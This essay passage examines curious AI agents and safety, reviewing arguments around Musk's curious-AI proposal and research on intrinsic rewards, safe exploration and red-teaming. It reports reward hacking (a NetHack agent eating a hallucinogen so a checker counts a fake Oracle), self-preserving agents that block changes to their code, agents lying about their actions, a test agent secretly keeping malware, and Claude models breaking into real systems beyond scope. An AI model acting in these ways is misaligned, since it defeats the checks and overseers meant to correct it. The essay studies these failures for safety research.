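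How an AI would treat people depends partly on which kind of curiosity it has. An agent rewarded for information gain loses interest in anything it has finished learning about, which could include people. An agent rewarded for visiting all states equally often would stay interested in people, but it would have a reason to put them into every possible condition, including terrible ones.

The goal of understanding the universe is also ambiguous. Musk says a curious AI would want to know where humanity will go. Mowshowitz objects that this question is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere, and that an AI could make the universe easier to understand in other unwelcome ways. The objection works against an AI that wants its predictions to be correct, because a simpler world is easier to predict. It is weaker against an AI that wants to keep learning, which would prefer a world with plenty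 left to discover.

### Training exactly this motive

Alexander's other main objection is that nobody could build a maximally curious AI even if it were a good idea. Suppose developers reward an AI whenever it acts curiously and penalise it when it doesn't. It uncovers Maya cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. Alexander lists several motives that would all produce this record:

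- It wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it is powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because it can be completely certain about empty space.
- It is curious only about things that already exist. It might stop people from having children, who would just make the world more complicated.
- It is drawn to complexity, as a mathematical formula defines it. It might replace people with random noise, which is more complex by some definitions.

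The last of these is the noisy-TV problem on a larger scale. A reward for learning progress would avoid that failure, but Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have some dull thing that satisfies them extremely well. The endless Pong rallies of Burda and colleagues' curious agents are a small example.

Alexander accepts that every AI developer faces this problem, but thinks it is harder to solve for curiosity than for obedience. Companies already use obedient AI for office work, so they can discover its faults before it becomes very powerful. Motives close to the right kind of curiosity may also be unusually nasty, since one is a wish to dissect people. And an owner can tell an obedient AI to be curious and later tell it to stop, while a maximally curious AI has no reason to stop when asked.

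This comparison assumes that an obedient superintelligence is possible, which Musk doubts. Rob Bensinger, whom Mowshowitz quotes, rejects the choice and says people can call for an international ban on building superintelligence. Musk worries about programming morality into an AI because an AI trained to follow a rule might flip to the opposite. Alexander finds little evidence that this happens, and notes that if it did, a curious AI could also flip and come to prefer dull moon dust to interesting cities.

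Musk has also suggested checking whether an AI cares about truth by having it design a technology and seeing whether the technology works, since a design that gets the physics wrong will fail. Patel replied that an AI could be right about physics and still lie to people about what it had done. A working rocket engine is good evidence that its designer understands engines, but it reveals very little about what the designer wants. Musk agreed that developers would need tools to look inside an AI and trace where a deceptive thought came from.

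### When curiosity competes with other goals

Curiosity could cause trouble even if nobody makes it an AI's main purpose. Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera, expects designers to write a curiosity term into the reward of advanced AI because training in a complex world won't succeed without one. Byrnes thinks this term would make the AI more capable but less aligned, meaning less likely to try to do what people want.

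A commenter defended curiosity with the example of an AI that has to save someone from a burning house and needs to be curious enough to consider every option. Byrnes answered that this is a point about whether the rescue would succeed, and not about whether the AI would attempt one. In Byrnes's version, the person inside is called Steve. The AI cares about Steve's welfare, but it is torn because it is also curious about what people do when they are on fire. Suppose its reward is

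Steve's welfare + β × information gained

and that an immediate rescue scores 10 for welfare and 0 for information, while a short delay scores 8 and 1. With β at 1, the delay is worth 9 and the AI goes straight in. With β at 3, the delay is worth 11, so it waits and watches.

Byrnes adds that a sophisticated enough AI without the curiosity term would still look for every way to save Steve because it wanted him to live, just as people read very dull books when they need something in them.

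The two terms conflict whenever the bonus doesn't fade or cancel out. Byrnes suggests switching the drive off once the AI is sophisticated enough, but this may only partly solve the problem, since agents can keep exploring after their bonus is gone. The prediction about designers is less certain, because most of today's language-model agents were first trained on human text, and many explore without a separate curiosity reward.

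### Adding a motive for kindness

Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, argues that developers should add a term for kindness towards people to an AI's reward, alongside the one for curiosity. An AI driven only by curiosity might explore dangerous or unethical areas because they are new. Also training it on human approval could make matters worse, because it might learn to appear selfless while pursuing its own aims.

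Hewson defines kindness as a motive to maximise another individual's reward. The AI can't observe that reward, so it uses itself as a stand-in and assumes that the other person wants what it would want and would act as it would act. For a chatbot, the training works like this:

1. The model replies to a message.
2. It writes the next message on the other person's behalf.
3. The program swaps the names, so that the model takes the other person's place in the conversation.
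4. The program works out the reward that the other person would have received, and trains the model on it.

Hewson acknowledges serious gaps in the method. People's goals often differ from the model's, and the method has no way to find out what people's goals are. Training on human approval probably also makes the model worse at taking another person's perspective. The method also accounts only for the person in the conversation, who might ask for help harming someone else.

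The paper reports no experiment, so it is unclear whether the method would make a model kinder. The model also writes the reply that determines its reward, so it might learn to imagine easily satisfied people. Like curiosity, kindness would be a separate term in the design, but its effect would depend on its weight relative to the other terms. Alexander's objection applies to kindness too, because developers don't know how to train exactly that motive.

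### An agent that can falsify its observations

One formal argument in favour of curiosity comes from Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They consider an agent with access to a "delusion box", a device that can replace the agent's observations with anything it likes. A capable robot might build one by tampering with its own camera or with the hardware that delivers its reward. Ring and Orseau compare four idealised agents that differ only in what they try to maximise.

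| Agent | What it wants | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward signal | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached its goal | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of what it will observe | Makes its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | To rule out as many possible worlds as it can | Avoids constant use |

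Ring and Orseau calculate that if the reward-seeking agent expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will start using the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from the box, which shows it only what its own program produces and so can't help it learn about the world outside. Orseau had defined this kind of agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) as one that needs no teacher and aims only to explore its world as well as possible.

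Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it gets the maximum reward as long as its code stays intact. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, but it must also keep investigating the world. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI.

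This supports part of Musk's case, since an agent that seeks knowledge keeps paying attention to the real world. But Ring and Orseau judge an agent by whether it behaves as its designer intended, and they don't consider what it does to people. An agent that prevents others from modifying its code would also be hard to correct. Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems, and their agents have unlimited computing power. The worlds they consider contain no chance events. In a world with chance events, a knowledge-seeking agent could run into the noisy-TV problem, so later versions seek information gain instead.

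Curiosity may not be the only protection against self-delusion. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends defining an agent's goal in terms of its model of the world rather than its raw observations. An agent that wants the house to be clean would then gain nothing from a false picture of a clean house. This requires an accurate model, but an agent without one has simpler problems, since it might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer.

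### Exploring where some mistakes are permanent

Musk's critics and Byrnes worry about agents that value knowledge for its own sake. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove a result that applies even to agents that explore only to earn more reward. So replacing an agent's curiosity with a calculation of how much reward exploring would bring wouldn't necessarily make it safe.

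An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in the long run, it does as well as any agent could from its current position, in any world whose behaviour a computer program could generate. This requirement seems modest because it allows any number of early mistakes. Even an agent stuck at the bottom of a pit counts as optimal if nothing it does there makes any difference.

The demand is dangerous. Suppose the office robot has pulled a lever ten times and nothing has happened. In some possible world that matches everything it has seen, the eleventh pull gives the highest possible reward forever. The robot has to do well in that world too, so it can't give up after ten pulls. The same argument applies after any number of pulls, so it can never stop for good. If each pull has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 500 pulls is about 0.7%, and that chance falls towards zero with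 more pulls.

The theorem applies equally to every action and every sequence of actions. Given enough time, the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to get itself destroyed. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent that can't reach any danger has lost most of its abilities.

The proof assumes that the real world has no "heaven", meaning no course of action that leads to almost perfect reward forever. An agent that found one could safely stop exploring. The result also doesn't specify how long destruction takes. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, so that every mistake is reversible. Mistakes are also reversible in Atari games, where an agent that dies in Montezuma's Revenge just starts again.

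The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee. Suppose action A always gives 0.5, while action B gives 0 until some unknown moment and 1 from then on. There is a 25% chance that B already gives 1, and a 50% chance that it never will. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying B once at the start raises the expected average reward, weighted towards the near future, from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries B at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that B will never give a reward rises to 102 in 103. Another attempt would lower the expected average to at most about 0.46, so the ideal explorer sticks with A. It might miss a reward that arrives later, but it doesn't have to try everything.

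Cohen and colleagues' solution is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person. Mentee lets the mentor act more often when it expects to learn a lot from doing so. The rest of the time, it takes the actions it expects to earn the most reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its need for help falls to zero. The proof assumes that the way the mentor actually acts is among the possibilities Mentee considers, and that Mentee doesn't give equal weight to rewards across an infinite future.

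One experiment tested Mentee, an agent that can ask a mentor for help, on a 10-by-10 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help in about 7% of steps.

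Like Mentee, two of those three agents explored to gain information, but Mentee left the risky steps to its mentor. Mentee can still come to harm if it acts on its own after wrongly judging an unfamiliar action to be safe. It also needs a mentor who won't cause a disaster. In the test, the mentor knew where every trap was, but people supervising an AI in unfamiliar territory might not.

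## Experiments on curiosity and safety

Most arguments about curious AI concern agents that don't exist yet. There are fewer experiments on existing agents, and an early one showed that a sensible intrinsic reward could lead to unwanted behaviour.

### An intrinsic reward that led to cheating

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, trained agents to play NetHack, a game in which the player explores a deep dungeon full of monsters. The game reports many events in short messages, such as "The door opens." The researchers gave pairs of messages to the language model Llama 2 and asked which one it preferred. They then trained a network to give each message a score m that matched Llama 2's choices. In slightly simplified form, the agent's intrinsic reward was

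intrinsic reward = m / N^β

where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game and β sets how quickly the reward fades. Messages with low scores earned nothing.

This is only partly a curiosity reward. Dividing by N favours new events, as a visit-count bonus does, but m reflects Llama 2's general knowledge of what a player should do. Many of the messages Llama 2 rated highest were about exploring, so the agent earned a reward for opening a door before it had seen what was on the other side.

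Surprisingly, an agent trained only on the intrinsic reward scored higher in the game than one trained on the score itself, and it survived longer.

The trouble appeared in a task with a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level of the dungeon. With the task reward and the intrinsic reward together, the agent succeeded in about 30% of games, yet it almost never left the first level. It had learned to do the following:

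1. It survives for thousands of steps until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It kills the monster and eats the corpse.
3. It starts to hallucinate, so other monsters look like characters from elsewhere in the game.
4. It finds a monster and doesn't attack, even if the monster attacks first.
5. If it survives for long enough while hallucinating, the monster eventually looks like the Oracle.
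6. The program that checks the task detects an Oracle nearby and records a success.

The agent with only the task reward did not discover this trick. Klissarov and colleagues call the problem "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards can each produce acceptable behaviour alone and unwanted behaviour together. But the flaw was in the task reward, which counted a hallucinated Oracle as a real one. The agent with only that reward learned nothing useful, so it may have lacked the skill to cheat. The intrinsic reward probably supplied that skill by teaching the agent to fight and stay alive.

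The cheating also depended on how the researchers worded their instructions to Llama 2. When they reworded the instructions but kept nearly the same meaning, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle instead. A designer who read both versions would have had little chance of predicting which one would lead to cheating.

### An intrinsic reward that failed when the world changed

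In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) used a computer search to find intrinsic rewards for small grid puzzles with keys and doors. Each candidate reward gave the agent four needs: to see new views, to pick things up, to drop them, and to open or close doors and boxes. The agent gained reward when it satisfied a need and lost reward when a need grew. One of the selected rewards also helped on a puzzle Metoyer had kept out of the search, where it beat both the task reward alone and a simple novelty bonus, although the agent solved the puzzle in only 4 of 20 runs.

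Metoyer then retrained agents with one extra action, which set all four needs to zero. On a locked-door puzzle, the average success rate during training fell from 83% to 14%, below that of agents with only the task reward. The formula prevents an endless loop like the ring of flickering screens, because an agent can gain at most 0.64 from its needs in one episode. But an agent can collect the whole 0.64 by using the extra action once at the start, and picking up the key then earns nothing extra. This explains why the reward stopped guiding the agents, but not why they did worse than agents without it.

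Metoyer published the prediction of a collapse before running the test, which makes the result more convincing. Only one of the four needs resembles curiosity, however, so the experiment is about intrinsic rewards in general. It shows that a reward tested in one environment may be unsafe in another, even if the only difference is a new button.

### Curiosity as part of a risk score

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, treat curiosity as a possible cause of disaster. They tested 13 language models and gave each a score for the risk of "loss of control", in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI:

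risk score = misaligned motive × harmful capability × evasion of monitoring

The motive score is the average of scores for curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety). Huang and colleagues define curiosity as a drive to explore beyond the assigned task or authorised scope, so it counts as a fault by definition.

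They measure it with two tests and average the results:

- **Clarifying questions.** The model receives 200 ambiguous requests. Its score is the share of cases in which it asks what the person meant.
- **Risky exploration.** The model answers 150 multiple-choice questions that set the chance to explore something unknown against a safety cost. Its score is the share of cases in which it chooses to explore.

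Curiosity scores were generally lower than those for sycophancy and favouring AI, which were around 0.5 or higher in many models. Qwen3.5-27B, which the researchers later retrained, had a curiosity score of at most 0.3.

Clarifying questions arguably shouldn't count towards a risk score. A model that asks what someone meant leaves the decision with that person, which is nearly the opposite of exceeding its authority. Suppose developers train a model that never asks clarifying questions to ask them every time. Its curiosity score rises by 0.5 and its motive score by 0.1. If the motive score started at 0.4, the overall risk score rises by a quarter, although the model has probably become safer. Huang and colleagues reason that asking shows how readily a model recognises gaps in its knowledge. That makes it a reasonable measure of curiosity in the ordinary sense, but not of a misaligned motive.

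The second test fits their definition better, but it measures caution as well as curiosity. Two equally curious models will get different scores if one gives safety more weight. The test also records which option a model picks in a written scenario, and earlier experiments found that models described as curious don't always explore when given something to explore.

Huang and colleagues then ran the models as agents in 20 simulated scenarios, with 20 versions of each. An agent failed if it carried out a particular harmful action and a GPT-4.1 monitor didn't detect it. Across the 13 models, the risk score had a correlation of 0.84 with the average failure rate. Curiosity is one-fifth of one factor in this combined score, so the correlation can't establish how well curiosity alone predicts failure.

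The scenarios don't isolate curiosity either. Five of the 20 assume it as the motive. In one of these, an agent has to analyse and delete a piece of malware, but secretly keeps a copy. The description attributes this to intense curiosity. But in the published example, the agent was instructed to store the dangerous part in a hidden folder before the deletion, so an obedient agent with no curiosity would also fail the test.

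In the retraining experiment, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on examples of good behaviour for one, three or all five motives.

| Motives covered by the training | Failure rate | Average on general ability tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 86.2 |
| The highest-scoring motive | 28% | 85.2 |
| Three, without curiosity or power-seeking | 25% | 85.7 |
| All five | 25% | 83.5 |

Adding curiosity and power-seeking to the training did not reduce failures further, and the model lost some general ability. This is consistent with curiosity playing little part in the failures. But the model's curiosity score was low to begin with, and the other three motives got less training in the five-motive version. To keep the total amount of training similar, the researchers went through the three-motive examples three times and the five-motive examples only twice.

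### Exploring within a cost limit

A designer who wants a curious agent to avoid damage could subtract a penalty from its reward, but a large enough bonus would outweigh the penalty. Research on safe exploration usually keeps the two apart:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

where d is the most damage the designer will accept in one run. The curiosity bonus is part of the reward, so a larger bonus doesn't raise the limit.

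The difficulty is staying within the safety limit during learning, when the agent doesn't yet know what its actions will lead to. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) uses the agent's uncertainty both to guide exploration and to keep it safe. In the version for camera images, the agent learns several models of its world and earns a bonus for going where their predictions differ. It must also choose behaviour that stays within the limit under the most pessimistic of those models. As the agent learns, the predictions converge and more kinds of behaviour qualify as safe. After a fixed number of episodes, the bonus ends and the agent pursues its task.

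The researchers compared ActSafe with two other agents on simple simulated control problems. One was just as free to seek uncertainty but had no cost limit, and it crossed the safety boundary. The other had a limit but applied it to its average prediction instead of the pessimistic one, and it also incurred costs. ActSafe incurred none over ten episodes, although it ended with somewhat lower task performance. It was still curious, so the cautious limit accounts for the difference in safety.

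They also compared ActSafe with an agent that had no curiosity and pursued only the task reward. In three simulated navigation tasks with sparse rewards, ActSafe did much better and exceeded its limit just once. Curiosity helps because an agent that never tries uncertain but permitted behaviour can't find out how much more of the world is safe. These agents had 200,000 steps of practice before the limit applied, so the method doesn't make the beginning of learning safe.

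Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, leave the bonus on while the agent works at its task. Their agent also has a cautious fallback policy, which may perform poorly but stays within the limit. Before each action, the program adds up

cost so far + pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come

where the estimate assumes that the fallback policy takes over after this action. If the sum reaches d, the fallback policy acts instead. Suppose the limit is 10 and a robot has already used up 6. An action with an estimated future cost of 3 makes 9 and goes ahead. One with an estimate of 5 makes 11, so the fallback policy steps in.

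This rule does not depend on reward, so it gives the same protection however large the curiosity bonus is. Wendl and colleagues prove that the agent stays within the limit with high probability if the fallback policy is safe and the agent estimates its uncertainty accurately. In their experiments, the agent stayed within the limit throughout learning in every task. In one task, a real remote-controlled car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. After training, the car earned roughly twice as much reward as it had with the fallback policy alone.

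Wendl and colleagues also varied the size of the curiosity bonus in a simulation where the agent swings a pole upright. A medium bonus worked best, because the agent explored too little with a small one and explored so much with a large one that it collected less reward. In this design, a badly chosen bonus size mainly reduces performance.

Another approach is to correct individual moves. *Platform-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safe Exploration of Cluttered Environments* (Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues, 2025) rewards a robot for mapping new areas. If the robot's next move would hit an obstacle on its map, a filter replaces that move with the permitted one closest in direction, and the robot receives a penalty for the attempt. But As and colleagues warn that such filters can make exploration arbitrarily poor, because they block bad moves without helping the agent find good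 ones.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) uses pseudo-counts, a tool from curiosity research, to discourage an agent from approaching danger. In earlier work on Atari games, pseudo-counts gave an agent a bonus in unfamiliar places. Here they add an "intrinsic cost" when the agent gets close to dangers it remembers. This significantly reduced constraint violations, and task performance was about the same as with other methods.

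All these methods need someone to define the cost function. This is fairly easy when the harm is a collision, but much harder when a language-model agent might read private files or mislead its user. The guarantees also depend on assumptions, such as a safe fallback policy, under which the theorem about agents that must keep testing possible traps does not apply.

### Curiosity in safety testing

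Developers can also use curiosity to look for a model's faults. In automated red-teaming, one language model writes prompts and earns a reward when another model gives an unacceptable reply. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the testing model tends to produce too little variety, partly because nothing directs it towards new prompts. The paper therefore adds two terms to its reward:

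total reward = unacceptability of the reply − departure from the original model + randomness + novelty of the prompt

The novelty term rewards the testing model for trying something else once it has found one weakness. This can give developers a wider range of failures to fix. Amayuelas and colleagues' objection that varied output isn't curiosity matters less here, because the testers want variety.

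A year later, *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) used a similar bonus to make a model's ordinary replies more varied. The standard version applied the bonus only where the model departed from its most likely next token, about 20% of the time. In a summarisation task, extending the bonus to 60% of tokens increased variety by 3% on average. Extending it to every token left variety about the same as at 20% and lowered the score for matching human preferences from 0.95 to 0.88.

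### What a better experiment would measure

The best-known cases of AI agents causing trouble in the real world don't seem to have been caused by curiosity. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and recklessly pursued their assigned tasks.

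A few experiments have changed only an agent's motive to explore, but they measured outcomes less serious than harm. The study of varied replies measured text quality. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) trained language-model agents under identical conditions with and without a small intrinsic penalty that broadened their exploration. With the penalty, the number of invalid actions after the first one fell from 9.9 to 4.7 per episode on one set of tasks and from 10.1 to 5.1 on another. An invalid action is just one the environment doesn't accept, so the result concerns competence more than safety.

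The main thing missing is a controlled study that varies curiosity alone in a capable agent and measures the resulting harm. Researchers could train copies of one model with different curiosity weights, then give them the same tools and tasks on an isolated computer. Some forbidden files would help with the task, and others would be interesting but useless. If the more curious copies opened more of the useless files, curiosity would be the likely cause. If all the copies opened mainly the useful ones, the problem would be recklessness in pursuing the task. The researchers would also have to compare the copies' abilities, because a curiosity reward can make an agent better at cheating, as it probably did in NetHack, without making it more inclined to cheat.
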